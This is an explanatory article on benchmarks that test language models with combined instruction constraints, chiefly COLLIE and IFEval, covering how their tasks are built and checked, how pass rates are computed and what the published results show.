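# Benchmarks that combine several instruction constraints: how they are built, what they show and how they are scored

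## What is a compositional constraint, and what do single-constraint tests measure?

A compositional constraint is a requirement made up of several smaller ones, all of which a single answer must satisfy. Researchers use such constraints to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because ordinary requests tend to come with conditions. For example, a user might ask for a summary that has five bullet points, stays under 200 words and mentions the budget. A benchmark in this field is a fixed set of requests and a method for scoring the answers.

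Take a small case. Someone asks a model for one paragraph about a harbour at night. The paragraph must have exactly three sentences, each sentence must have exactly eight words, and the third word of the paragraph must be "soft". The model writes:

> Under the soft lamps, fishing boats rock gently. Gulls sleep in rows along the harbour wall. A bell rings once, and then the tide turns.

The answer has three sentences and the third word is "soft", but the last sentence has nine words. Few readers would notice the error, and deleting "then" would fix it, but the answer as written meets only two of the three requirements.

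Each of those requirements is a constraint, meaning something that an answer either meets or does not. Constraints apply to different units of text, called levels. "Soft" in third place is a word-level constraint, eight words per sentence is a sentence-level one, and three sentences per paragraph is a paragraph-level one. In *COLLIE*, the best-known benchmark to span these levels, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2023) add a level for characters and another for passages of several paragraphs. They call the smallest constraint that they check on its own a base constraint. Constraints can also be divided into lexical ones, which concern the words or letters that appear, and structural ones, which concern how the text divides up and how long the parts are. The harbour request has one lexical constraint and two structural ones.

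Composition is the way a task joins its constraints. In the harbour request, all three apply at once. A request can also put constraints in sequence (summarise the article, then translate the summary), attach a condition (if the article is in French, answer in French), or nest one of these forms inside another. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) describes all four forms but covers only simultaneous constraints, the most common form in this literature. It also notes that some papers write "instruction" where others write "constraint".

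The next step is to check whether the answer complies. For the harbour request, a short program called a checker can do this by splitting the text into sentences and words and counting them. Counting doesn't work for every requirement. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a request for a "funny tone", where the standard for success is unclear even to a person. For such requirements, researchers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the answer and decides whether it meets each requirement. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses programs for keyword counts and similar checks, and mostly an LLM judge for requirements such as keeping up the persona of a tour guide.

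### Two ways to count success

Suppose a model answers the harbour request three times. The first answer is the paragraph above. The second is the same paragraph without "then". The third also leaves out "then", but opens with "Under soft lamps the fishing boats rock gently", which has the required length of eight words but puts "soft" second instead of third.

| Answer | Three sentences | Eight words in each | Third word is "soft" | All three |
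|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "then" | met | not met | met | no |
| Without "then" | met | met | met | yes |
| Opening "Under soft lamps" | met | met | not met | no |

Seven of the nine constraints hold, so the per-constraint pass rate is 78%. One of the three answers satisfies every constraint, so the full pass rate is 33%.

To write this generally, let there be $m$ answers, let answer $i$ carry $k_i$ constraints, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if answer $i$ meets its constraint $j$ and 0 if it does not. Then

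$$\text{per-constraint pass rate} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k_i} s_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} k_i}, \qquad \text{full pass rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{k_i} s_{ij}.$$

The full pass rate multiplies the $s_{ij}$ values for each answer, so a single zero makes the whole answer score zero. Papers use several names for the same two quantities. Zhou and colleagues use "instruction-level accuracy" and "prompt-level accuracy", while Harada and colleagues trace the alternatives "soft satisfaction rate" and "hard satisfaction rate" to an earlier benchmark, FollowBench.

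Neither rate determines the other. If both misses in the table had been in one answer, the per-constraint rate would still be 78%, but the full pass rate would be 67%. When every answer has the same number of constraints $k$ and the per-constraint rate is $p$, the full pass rate can be anywhere from $1-k(1-p)$ (or zero, if that is negative) to $p$, depending on how the misses are spread across answers. At a per-constraint rate of 90%, the full pass rate is between 70% and 90% with three constraints. With ten, it is between 0% and 90%, so a high per-constraint rate is a poor guide to how many answers a user could accept as they are.

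### From CommonGen to IFEval

Early tests of constrained writing mostly used one type of constraint. In *CommonGen* (2019), the model has to write a sensible sentence containing a few everyday words, such as "guitar", "sit", "front" and "microphone". The dataset has 35,141 such word sets, according to *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2023), and the 1,497 in its test portion average about four words each.

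Models at the time, such as BART and T5, fell far short of people on this task. Their sentences were grammatical but described implausible scenes. By July 2023, Yao and colleagues considered fixed tasks of this kind easy for the strongest models, and in their own experiments most of the five models they tried had little trouble writing a sentence with three given words. This applies only to the lexical constraint. *CommonGen* used its word lists to test common sense, and checking for three words does not show whether the scene is plausible.

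IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in November 2023, covers a much wider range, with 25 types of constraint in nine groups. Some are lexical, such as including a keyword, avoiding one, or using a given letter a set number of times. Others set the length in words, sentences or paragraphs. Many concern format or punctuation, such as putting the title in double angle brackets, using a fixed number of bullet points, writing the output in JSON (a standard data format), or avoiding commas. Zhou and colleagues chose only constraints that a simple program can check, because human evaluation is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and a model used as a judge may itself be wrong.

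The researchers built the benchmark's 541 prompts in four steps. They first appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to each of a set of basic requests. They then used a language model to identify illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under twenty words, and removed them. Next, a model rephrased the prompts so that a good score would not merely reflect familiarity with one stock wording. Finally, the researchers checked and edited the prompts by hand. They scored responses with a strict check and a looser one that ignores stray formatting and opening pleasantries.

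"One to three" makes IFEval sound more like a combined test than it is. Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *M-IFEval*, an extension of the benchmark to French, Spanish and Japanese, counted the original English prompts:

| Constraints in the prompt | Prompts | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One | 305 | 56% |
| Two | 179 | 33% |
| Three | 57 | 11% |

IFEval has 834 constraints in total, or about one and a half per prompt. More than half of the prompts have only one constraint, so the product in the full pass rate has a single factor for them. IFEval therefore mainly tests single constraints, though some prompts combine a few.

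In the first published scores, GPT-4, tested in November 2023, fully passed 76.89% of prompts and met 83.57% of individual constraints under the strict check. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model tested that August, scored 43.07% and 55.76%. GPT-4 missed 137 constraints across 125 prompts, so at least 113 of its failed answers missed exactly one. How many of those 113 prompts had only one constraint cannot be determined from these totals.

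A more recent result shows that the two rates can improve by different amounts on the same prompts. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), a paper on training models to predict several word fragments at a time, compares versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the full IFEval set of 541 prompts and 834 constraints. One of the new versions beat the conventionally trained one by 2.22 points on the full pass rate and by 0.96 points on the per-constraint rate. It gave twelve more fully correct answers but met only eight more constraints. These counts imply that its remaining misses fell in fewer answers. Each version was evaluated only once, so the improvement itself could be due to chance.

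### What a score near the ceiling leaves open

IFEval no longer separates the best models by much. Dong, Zhang and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 95.9% in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025). In Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement of February 2026, six leading models score between 90.9% (Claude Opus 4.5) and 94.8% (GPT-5.2). By November 2026, Xu and colleagues were describing frontier models as near perfect on it.

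These overall scores don't establish that the models can combine constraints reliably, because nine in ten prompts have only one or two constraints. GPT-5's score of 95.9% means it failed about 22 of the 541 prompts. If all 22 were among the 57 prompts with three constraints, it would have passed only 61% of those. There is no particular reason to think the failures were distributed that way, but the overall score can't rule it out.

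Despite this ceiling, models still fail many single constraints. The same six models in Alibaba Cloud's table score 58.0% to 76.5% on IFBench, a later benchmark with 58 new constraint types that programs can also check. Dussolle and colleagues found larger failures outside English when they tested eight models, including GPT-4o and o1. On average, the models used the Spanish letter "ñ" a set number of times in 0.0% of responses and wrote Japanese without katakana, one of its scripts, in 14.3%. Those figures rest on four and seven prompts, respectively, so the exact values are unreliable, but bad luck alone is unlikely to explain why all eight models failed every "ñ" prompt.

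Dong and colleagues found that small changes in a familiar constraint can also affect whether a model follows it. They took 48 IFEval prompts with a word-count requirement and rewrote each one with "at least", "at most" and "around", at every length from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten, which made 10,944 prompts. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could satisfy "at most 600" on many prompts but fail the same prompts at "at most 610". The original benchmark uses a single prompt per case, so it tests only one length, and the result may differ at a nearby one. Larger models are affected too. GPT-5's score fell by 18.3% relative to its ordinary IFEval accuracy when Dong and colleagues counted it as successful only if it handled all ten close variants of a prompt.

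This makes combined tests harder to interpret. A model can fail a three-constraint task because the combination is hard, or because one of the constraints is hard on its own. Xu and colleagues' program-checked tasks carry one to three constraints, as IFEval's do, yet the best of their 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint on only 48.4% of the tasks. The number of constraints cannot fully explain this result. The tasks also use IFBench's constraint types and place them in conversations of several turns.

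### What a combined test could add

Tests of single constraints cannot show whether a model can satisfy those constraints together. Suppose the model's first attempt at the harbour paragraph had opened with "Under the soft lamps the fishing boats rock gently", which is nine words. Cutting either "the" leaves the required eight. Cutting the second keeps "soft" in third place, as required, but cutting the first moves it to second and produces the failed opening in the table. A model that makes the wrong cut may still pass a separate test of each constraint, because it fails only when fixing one constraint breaks another.

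To measure how the number of constraints affects performance, researchers need to add constraints while keeping the rest of the task the same. Harada and colleagues point out that IFEval doesn't allow this because its prompts with more constraints also have different underlying tasks, so a lower score might come from the tasks. Their own benchmark gives the same task description with one to ten compatible constraints.

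A combined test could also show whether a model can control several levels of text at once, which is different from following many constraints. A request to use ten given keywords has many constraints but hardly tests control over levels. The harbour request has only three, but the model has to track a position in the paragraph, a count inside each sentence and the number of sentences while writing about a harbour.

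One of IFEval's 25 constraint types mixes levels by fixing both the number of paragraphs and the first word of a particular paragraph. In Dussolle and colleagues' results, across eight models and four languages, the average success rate on this type was 67.6%, against 80.5% for the type that fixes only the number of paragraphs. Harada and colleagues left it out of their benchmark, citing it as an example of a constraint with a very low success rate even on its own. This is weak evidence that mixing levels is hard in itself. Only 12 IFEval prompts use the mixed type, the two types give different instructions for separating paragraphs, and an answer that must meet two requirements will fail more often than an answer that must meet one, even if the two requirements never interfere.

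The same example shows why constraint counts cannot be compared across benchmarks. The number of paragraphs and the opening word together count as one constraint in IFEval but would be two base constraints in *COLLIE*. A list of three required keywords is also one constraint in IFEval but three in *COLLIE*.

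## How does COLLIE build and check its tasks?

COLLIE is a framework for writing constraints on text, and COLLIE-v1 is a set of tasks that Yao and colleagues made with it. Its core is a formal grammar, which is a short list of rules for building valid expressions. Once a researcher has written a type of constraint in this grammar, programs find suitable numbers and words for the task, write the instruction in English and check the answer.

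In the grammar, the harbour request from the previous section looks like this:

$$(\text{level}(\xi)=\text{paragraph}) \wedge \text{count}(\xi,\text{sentence},\text{paragraph})=3 \wedge \text{count}(\xi,\text{word},\text{sentence})=8 \wedge \text{pos}(\xi,\text{word},3)=\text{"soft"}$$

The Greek letter $\xi$ (xi) stands for the whole answer, and $\wedge$ means "and". From left to right, the expression requires a paragraph, three sentences in that paragraph, eight words in each sentence, and "soft" as the third word. The expression omits the topic, a harbour at night, because the grammar cannot express it.

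### The grammar

The full set of rules is short. An arrow means "can take the form", and a vertical bar separates the options.

$$
\begin{aligned}
S &\to (\text{level}(\xi)=\ell) \wedge M \\
M &\to C \;\mid\; C \wedge M \;\mid\; C \vee M \\
C &\to \text{count}(T,\ell,v_{\text{str}} \mid \ell') \oplus v_{\text{num}} \;\mid\; \text{pos}(T,\ell,v_{\text{num}}) \circ v_{\text{str}} \\
T &\to \xi \;\mid\; \text{pos}(T,\ell,v_{\text{num}}) \\
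\ell &\to \text{char} \mid \text{word} \mid \text{sentence} \mid \text{paragraph} \mid \text{passage} \\
\circ &\to {=} \mid {\neq} \qquad\quad \oplus \to {=} \mid {\neq} \mid {>} \mid {<} \mid {\leq} \mid {\geq} \\
v_{\text{str}} &\in \Sigma^{*} \qquad\quad v_{\text{num}} \in \mathbb{Z}
\end{aligned}
$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $S$ | a complete specification |
| $M$ | one base constraint, or several joined by "and" or "or" |
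| $C$ | one base constraint |
| $T$ | the text that a base constraint applies to, either the whole answer or a part of it |
| $\xi$ | the whole answer |
| $\ell$, $\ell'$ | levels of text |
| $\wedge$, $\vee$ | "and", "or" |
| $\oplus$ | a comparison between two numbers |
| $\circ$ | a comparison between two strings, which are either equal or unequal |
| $v_{\text{num}}$ | a whole number set by the task ($\mathbb{Z}$ is the set of whole numbers, including negative ones) |
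| $v_{\text{str}}$ | a string set by the task ($\Sigma^{*}$ is the set of all sequences of characters) |

Every specification combines a generation level (whether the answer should be a word, sentence, paragraph or passage) with one or more base constraints. Base constraints are of two kinds, count and position.

A count constraint compares a number found in the text with a number set by the task. What it counts depends on the third slot in the brackets. If the slot holds a string, the constraint limits how often that string occurs, so $\text{count}(\xi,\text{word},\text{"happy"}) \leq 3$ allows "happy" at most three times. If it holds a level, the constraint limits how many smaller units each larger unit contains, so $\text{count}(\xi,\text{char},\text{sentence})=50$ requires exactly 50 characters in every sentence. Presence and absence need no separate rule, since a count constraint can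 require a word's count to be above zero or equal to zero.

A position constraint compares one unit of the text with a given string, as $\text{pos}(\xi,\text{word},3)=\text{"soft"}$ does in the harbour request. Negative numbers count back from the end, so $\text{pos}(\xi,\text{char},-1)\neq\text{"x"}$ rules out any answer whose last character is "x".

The rule for $T$ lets one position sit inside another. "The last sentence of the third paragraph" becomes

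$$\text{pos}(\text{pos}(\xi,\text{paragraph},3),\text{sentence},-1).$$

This reads from the inside out. The inner expression selects the third paragraph of the answer, and the outer one selects the last sentence of that paragraph. Adding another position layer, $\text{pos}(\ldots,\text{word},1)=\text{"soft"}$, would require that sentence to begin with "soft". The rules allow any number of layers, and a count constraint can apply to a selected part or to the whole answer.

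A count constraint can cover every sentence at once, but a position constraint always refers to a single place. To require that every sentence begin with "soft", Yao and colleagues have to write one position constraint for the first sentence, another for the second, and then an ellipsis, because the number of sentences isn't known in advance. Their Python implementation can express more than the published grammar in this respect. According to its documentation, it has an operation called ForEach, which applies a measurement to each unit in turn, and a setting for whether all, any, or at least some number of the results must match.

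### From a blank form to a scored answer

Building and scoring a task takes four stages. First, a researcher writes a constraint structure, which is an expression with blanks for numbers and strings. "A sentence with exactly $x$ words" is a structure, and "a sentence with exactly 5 words" is one constraint made from it. The researcher can also restrict the blanks, for example to between 5 and 10 words. In the code, the researcher defines this word-count structure by choosing a level (word), a measurement (count) and a comparison (equals). The resulting object can already check text, so given "This is a good sentence.", it returns True for a target of 5 and False for a target of 4.

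The second stage fills in the blanks, but some values make a task impossible. Yao and colleagues give the example of a two-word sentence beginning with "The", which has no grammatical answer. Other values leave a task possible but absurd, such as a sentence of 1,928 words. Combining constraints makes the problem worse, because often no English word would fit a word length and three letters picked at random.

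Yao and colleagues avoid this by working backwards from existing text. An extraction program takes a string from a corpus (a large collection of documents), measures the properties named in the structure, and uses the results as targets. For the word "prosperousness", for example, it finds a length of 14 letters, with "s", "o" and "n" as the 4th, 8th and 11th. The task is then to produce a word with those properties, which must be possible because "prosperousness" has them. In general, if $f$ is the measurement and $s$ the source text, the target is $v=f(s)$, so $s$ itself satisfies the constraint $f(\xi)=v$. All the values in a task come from the same text, so the constraints are also compatible with one another, which IFEval's randomly chosen combinations were not guaranteed to be.

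The same method makes implausible targets rare but doesn't exclude them. The targets follow the distribution of lengths and words in ordinary writing, and a 1,928-word sentence would become a target only if the sampled text contained one. Researchers can set a firm upper limit in the first stage.

Prohibitions need a different method because any text lacks almost every word in the language, so the program can't extract a single missing word from it. The researcher instead supplies a few candidates, such as "the", "and" and "of", and the program looks for ones that the source text doesn't contain.

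A natural solution exists only if the source text is natural, so the program filters the corpus first. It splits documents into paragraphs and, where needed, sentences. It then discards strings that look like captions, copyright notices or headings, or that contain web addresses, using different filters for different sources. The tests are crude. According to the 2023 preprint by Yao and colleagues, a string counts as a caption if fewer than six characters come before its first colon, as in "Photo: a green car." That rule would also discard a good sentence beginning "Note:". Losing good text matters little with millions of documents available, but a stray heading could produce a task with no sensible answer. The program then joins consecutive surviving paragraphs into passages. If it removes the fourth of nine paragraphs, it makes one passage from the first three and another from the last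 five.

Some odd material still gets through. One task in the released data requires three paragraphs that all end with the sentence "Light winds", because its source was a weather forecast for San Diego. The task can be solved, but the result would probably not read like ordinary prose. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that such leftover artefacts can lead to unnatural constraints.

In the third stage, a program called the renderer turns the completed expression into an instruction. It writes a phrase for each base constraint, starting from the template "Please generate a ... with ...", and joins the phrases. The English can be clumsy, as in a request for a word with "exactly 2 character 'v'". Researchers can have a language model polish the wording, but Yao and colleagues judged the rule-based instructions natural enough for all of COLLIE-v1. An advantage of fixed rules over free rewriting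 is that the instruction and the check come from the same expression, so they should require the same thing, although they can still differ over details such as what counts as a word.

In the fourth stage, a parser splits the answer into paragraphs, sentences, words or characters, evaluates the expression and returns True or False. The main score is the average of these results. It is a full pass rate, because an answer gets True only if the whole expression holds.

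The True or False verdict covers only what the expression contains, so a model can pass with an invented word or an incoherent passage. A task for a 14-letter word doesn't formally require a real word, and GPT-4, tested in July 2023, sometimes made up strings such as "coordinasor" to fit the letters better. Yao and colleagues measured both problems separately, without changing the verdict. They looked up the word answers in an English word list, to which they added eight rare words such as "antidisestablishmentarianism". For passages, they had GPT-4 rate coherence from 1 to 10 and averaged three ratings for each text.

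The parser also cannot distinguish the answer from other text in the response, so it counts an opening such as "Here is your paragraph." as a sentence. At least one passage task therefore includes an instruction to leave out labels such as "Paragraph 1" or "Answer:".

### What is in COLLIE-v1

COLLIE-v1 has 13 structures. The table shows them with simplified example values from Yao and colleagues. The last column gives the number of base constraints in each structure, counted according to the grammar.

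| Structure | Requirement, with example values | Units counted or picked out | Base constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| word01 | a word with at least 15 letters | character | 1 |
| word02 | a word with 10 letters, of which the 1st, 3rd and 9th are "s", "r" and "e" | character | 4 |
| word03 | a word with at most 10 letters, ending in "r" | character | 2 |
| sent01 | a sentence with exactly 82 characters, including spaces | character | 1 |
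| sent02 | a sentence with 10 words, of which the 3rd, 7th and 10th are "soft", "beach" and "math" | word | 4 |
| sent03 | a sentence with at least 20 words, none longer than six characters | word, character | 2 |
| sent04 | a sentence containing "soft", "beach" and "math" | word | 3 |
| para01 | a paragraph in which every sentence begins with "soft" | sentence, word | one per sentence |
| para02 | a paragraph with at least 4 sentences and without "the", "and" or "of" | sentence, word | 4 |
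| para03 | a paragraph with exactly 4 sentences of 10 to 15 words each | sentence, word | 3 |
| para04 | a paragraph with at least 3 sentences of at least 15 words each | sentence, word | 2 |
| para05 | a paragraph with 2 sentences, ending in "math" and "rock" | sentence, word | 3 |
| pass01 | a passage with 2 paragraphs, whose last sentences are "I sit." and "I cry." | paragraph, sentence | 3 |

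The required text is a word in three of the 13 structures, a sentence in four, a paragraph in five and a passage in one. Yao and colleagues class eight structures as multi-level and five as single-level. By the units in the table, only seven mix levels, so they must have used a slightly different criterion for one structure.

Most structures have between one and four base constraints, but individual tasks can have more. One para05 task requires five sentences ending in "truly", "war", "years", "Cholacaca" and "condition", which makes six base constraints. The tasks can also be considerably harder to satisfy than they appear in the table. For pass01, the required last sentences come from the source, and one task taken from an astronomy news story requires the model to reproduce a 40-word sentence exactly. As in IFEval, the number of constraints changes together with the task, so COLLIE-v1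 cannot isolate the effect of that number.

The sentences, paragraphs and passages come from three sources that differ in style. Wikipedia, with over six million English articles, covers the widest range of subjects. Common Crawl News, with 708,241 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, adds interviews and current events. Project Gutenberg adds fiction, history and biography from more than 50,000 public-domain documents. For single words, Yao and colleagues used an English word list without filtering it.

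Yao and colleagues sampled 300 documents from each of the three corpora and up to 100 strings from each document, so that very long books would not dominate. They then kept up to 100 sets of target values for each structure and source. They did some further work on the dataset by hand, although they describe writing the structures as the only manual stage of the framework. They read five of every 100 targets with the source text and adjusted the filters if they saw a systematic problem. In the preprint, they also mention manually filtering the examples for para02, para03 and pass01 to keep them clean and reasonably short.

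The preprint by Yao and colleagues reports that COLLIE-v1 has 2,080 tasks with 1,435 distinct prompts, but its conclusion gives 1,132 tasks. The version published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has the same inconsistency, with 2,080 in the abstract, introduction and dataset description and 1,132 in the conclusion. The abstract on the conference website also gives 1,132, while the project site and a later survey of benchmarks by Dong and colleagues give 2,080. The right figure is 2,080, since the ICLR paper uses it wherever it describes the dataset in detail. The smaller number is probably left over from an earlier draft. However, the preprint's appendix notes that Google's PaLM 2 refused two prompts out of 1,132, so some of the published experiments may have used a smaller set.

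The 2,080 tasks contain only 1,435 distinct prompts because different source texts can yield the same values. For example, "decaffeinated" and "andouillettes" both have 13 letters, so both produce the request for a word with at least 13 characters. The other 645 tasks, or 31%, repeat a prompt already in the set. An average over all 2,080 tasks therefore gives extra weight to common values, and a structure with few possible values, such as a minimum word length, has less variety than its number of tasks suggests.

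### One task from formula to verdict

The structure para05 shows how the stages fit together. With an asterisk for each blank, the version for two sentences is

$$
\begin{aligned}
(\text{level}(\xi)=\text{paragraph}) &\wedge \text{count}(\xi,\text{sentence},\text{paragraph})=* \\
&\wedge \text{pos}(\text{pos}(\xi,\text{sentence},1),\text{word},-1)=* \\
&\wedge \text{pos}(\text{pos}(\xi,\text{sentence},2),\text{word},-1)=*
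\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose the corpus contains this (invented) paragraph:

> Her brother taught evening classes in math. She spent most weekends climbing wet rock.

The extraction program counts two sentences and finds that their last words are "math" and "rock". These values replace the asterisks. In the style of the released tasks, the instruction then asks for a paragraph "with exactly 2 sentences" and "with sentences having the last word to be 'math', 'rock', respectively". The model never sees the source paragraph and can write about anything it likes. Suppose it writes:

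> Lena had one hour left before her exam in math. She spent it outside on a flat rock ledge.

The checker evaluates each part of the expression on this answer:

| Base constraint | Required | Found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sentences | 2 | 2 | met |
| Last word of sentence 1 | "math" | "math" | met |
| Last word of sentence 2 | "rock" | "ledge" | not met |

"And" joins the three constraints, so a single failure makes the verdict False. Deleting "ledge" would make it True. Joining the two endings with "or" in the original structure would also make it True, because the first sentence ends as required.

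COLLIE can also turn the mismatch into feedback for the model. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a word that should have two "v"s and three "i"s but has three and four. The feedback restates the task, then continues with "However, you generate a word with" and the numbers it found. For the answer above, the same pattern would give roughly this:

> Your task is to generate a paragraph with exactly 2 sentences, with the last words 'math' and 'rock'. However, you generate a paragraph with 2 sentences, with the last words 'math' and 'ledge'.

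This message is much more useful to a model than a bare False because it identifies the word to change. Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 such messages and let it retry each task up to three times.

The example also shows that partial credit depends on how the program divides the task. The grammar divides it into three base constraints, and the answer meets two of them, or 67%. But the released code stores para05 as two checks, one for the number of sentences and one for all the last words together, and the answer passes one of them, or 50%. The overall verdict is the same under both divisions.

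### What the grammar leaves out

The grammar can't express requirements about tone, sentiment, topic or factual accuracy. No combination of counts and positions is equivalent to "write a cheerful paragraph", "write about a harbour" or "give the correct date of the treaty". Yao and colleagues say that researchers can add new types of base constraint by supplying the corresponding check, and in the ICLR version they do this for parts of speech. They check a constraint such as "a sentence with verbs" with a tagging program that labels each word as a verb, noun and so on. In their example, "Apple is looking at buying U.K. startup for $1 billion", the verb count is two, which implies that the tagger doesn't treat "is" as a verb, though a person might well count three. They also suggest adding a sentiment classifier, which would make the result depend even more on a model's judgement.

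Checks that only count and compare are much easier to add. In *Self-Steering Language Models*, Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write programs for COLLIE's sentence and paragraph tasks, each time showing it examples only for other structures. The results of its checking functions closely matched those of the correct ones.

The grammar also cannot express some purely structural requirements. Each base constraint compares part of the answer with a fixed number or string, so the grammar cannot directly require that the first and last sentences have the same length, whatever that length is. It can express a condition on the answer itself by using "or". For instance, "if the paragraph opens with 'When', it has three sentences" is equivalent to "the first word is not 'When', or there are three sentences". But it cannot express a request to answer in French if the user's article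 is in French, because it has no symbol for any text other than the answer.

COLLIE-v1 uses only part of what remains. The grammar offers both "and" and "or", but all 13 structures join their constraints with "and", so the dataset tests only constraints that must hold simultaneously. No structure uses "not equal", and none limits how often a particular word may occur beyond requiring or forbidding it. Positions are nested at most two layers deep. The released word02 and sent02 tasks fix the letters or words in 4th, 8th and 11th place, and an automatic method for improving prompts picked up this pattern in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026). Its prompt for COLLIE mentions exactly these three positions and includes a warning that a program will check the model's output.

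Yao and colleagues intended researchers to use the framework to add harder structures as models improved. The need for these has grown, since Grand and colleagues found that o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, passed 95% of the sentence tasks and 99% of the paragraph tasks they gave it. A new structure could, for example, fix the first word of the last sentence in each of several paragraphs and limit the length of those sentences. The existing grammar can express this for any given number of paragraphs, and the extraction program could take the values from the same three corpora.

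## What did COLLIE find, and what does a high score on it mean now?

In July 2023, Yao and colleagues tested five models on COLLIE. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, satisfying every constraint in an average of 50.9% of its answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 scored far lower, followed by two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Alpaca-7B. Newer models have since replaced all five, and the best of them score 99%, so the 2023 results are now mainly useful for what they show about the tasks.

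The prompts were zero-shot, with no worked examples. Each model answered every prompt several times at a temperature of 0.7, which makes repeated answers differ. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered each prompt 20 times. For the other models, the main text and the appendix give different numbers (20 or 30 for PaLM 2, and 5 or 10 for the small models). Adding worked examples would probably not have changed the scores much. In a preliminary run on an earlier version of the dataset, GPT-4 scored 40.7% without an example and 39.4% with one, which suggests that it understood the instructions but had trouble carrying them out.

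Results varied widely between the 13 structures. Yao and colleagues sort most of them into three groups:

| Result in July 2023 | Structures |
|---|---|
| Little trouble for most models | word01 (a minimum word length), sent04 (three given words in a sentence), para01 (a given first word in every sentence) |
| Success rates of 40% to 70% for GPT-4, poor results for the others | word03 (a maximum word length and a given last letter), para04 (minimum numbers of sentences and words), para05 (given last words), pass01 (given last sentences) |
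| Very hard for all five | word02 and sent02 (given letters or words at several positions), sent01 (an exact number of characters), para03 (an exact number of sentences, with a range of words in each) |

Models scored about the same on a given constraint structure whether the target values came from Wikipedia, news articles or old books. The form of a constraint mattered more than its particular words and numbers.

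### Position and counting

GPT-4 always succeeded when a sentence had to begin with a given word, but only 40% to 60% of the time when the sentence had to end with one. All five models struggled with positions in between, such as the third and seventh words of a ten-word sentence. Position mattered more than whether the unit was a letter, a word or a sentence.

This order makes sense for a program that writes from left to right. It can simply start with a required first word. To end on "math", it has to lead the sentence to that word and then stop. To make "beach" the seventh word, it has to write exactly six words that "beach" can follow.

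However, the size of the effect is uncertain because the structures differ in more than position. The para01 tasks fix only first words, whereas the sent02 tasks fix three words and the exact length of the sentence. If a model met each of the four sent02 constraints 60% of the time, independently, it would meet all four in only 13% of its answers. The sent02 tasks could therefore be very hard even if a middle position were no harder than a final one.

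Yao and colleagues report that models counted characters more successfully in a word than in a sentence, and that exact targets were harder than ranges, which were harder than a single upper or lower limit. Characters are generally awkward for language models because the models process text in tokens, which are often whole words or fragments of words, rather than letter by letter.

Much of the second pattern arises because the same counting skill earns a higher score when a constraint accepts more lengths. Suppose a model aims for a sentence of 82 characters and is equally likely to produce any length from 72 to 92. It hits exactly 82 about 5% of the time, lands between 80 and 84 about 24% of the time, and satisfies "at least 82" about 52% of the time. If it aimed for 100 with the same spread, it would satisfy "at least 82" every time.

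The comparisons behind these patterns also change two things at once. The word task sets a minimum ("at least 15 letters") while the sentence task sets an exact number ("exactly 82 characters"), so the gap between them could come from the unit, the type of target or both. Comparing the exact target with the range has the same problem, because the first is in characters and the second is in words. The closest to a fair comparison is between para04 and para03, which both limit the number of sentences in a paragraph and the number of words in each sentence. GPT-4 had partial success on para04, where both limits are minimums. All the models did badly on para03, which fixes the number of sentences and adds an upper limit on their length.

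### Does combining constraints make them harder?

Yao and colleagues conclude that combining constraints makes a task considerably harder. For example, they compare word01, which asks for a word with at least a certain number of letters, with sent03, which asks for a sentence of at least 20 words, all of them short. They treat sent03 as word01 with a sentence-level constraint added, and every model did worse on sent03.

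But the two tasks have little in common. One needs a single long word and the other needs twenty or more short ones, so the limit on letters has changed from a minimum to a maximum and now applies at least twenty times. A model that kept each word within the limit 97% of the time would do so for every word of a 20-word sentence only 54% of the time. That drop would occur even if the instruction didn't mention the number of words. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of adding a constraint with the effects of moving from word level to sentence level and writing a longer text.

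A cleaner test would use matched tasks that call for the same kind of sentence with only the word-count requirement, with only the limit on word length, and with both. COLLIE-v1 has no such sets of tasks. If a model met the first requirement alone 80% of the time and the second alone 70% of the time, and the two didn't affect each other, it would meet both 56% of the time. Only a score clearly below 56%, not just below 70%, would show interference.

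*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) credits COLLIE with showing that combining constraints makes tasks harder. It also points out that COLLIE uses fixed combinations and doesn't systematically vary the number of constraints, which is a good reason to doubt that COLLIE showed this.

The other COLLIE results show that in 2023 it mattered a great deal which constraints a task contained. They don't suggest that the number of constraints was decisive either. Most models could write a sentence containing three given words, which is three base constraints, but none could reliably write a sentence with an exact number of characters, which is one.

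### Repeated attempts and feedback

GPT-4 answered every prompt 20 times, so Yao and colleagues also calculated its pass@20, the share of tasks on which at least one of the 20 answers passes. It was a little above 63%, compared with 32% for GPT-3.5.

That is surprisingly low for a model that passed about half the time. If GPT-4 had had a 50% chance of passing each task, it would have solved practically all of them within 20 attempts. Its successes must have been concentrated in certain tasks. Assuming that both averages cover the same tasks, GPT-4 passed about two-thirds of them roughly four times in five and failed the rest on all 20 attempts, so drawing more samples hardly helped with those.

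Feedback helped only to a point. When GPT-4 had up to three retries with COLLIE's corrective messages, its score rose by 20% early on. This must be a relative increase, because 20 points on top of 50.9% would exceed the final result. It then levelled off at 66%, about the same as GPT-4's pass@5. In other words, four attempts with detailed corrections did about as well as five attempts without any. (The figures don't fit together perfectly, since pass@20 can't be lower than pass@5. The averages may have been weighted differently.)

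The word02, sent01 and sent02 tasks stayed hard even with feedback. Feedback could tell GPT-4 that its sentence had 79 characters and needed 82, but the model still had to find a change that added exactly three, and the feedback did not make it better at counting characters.

### Scores since 2023

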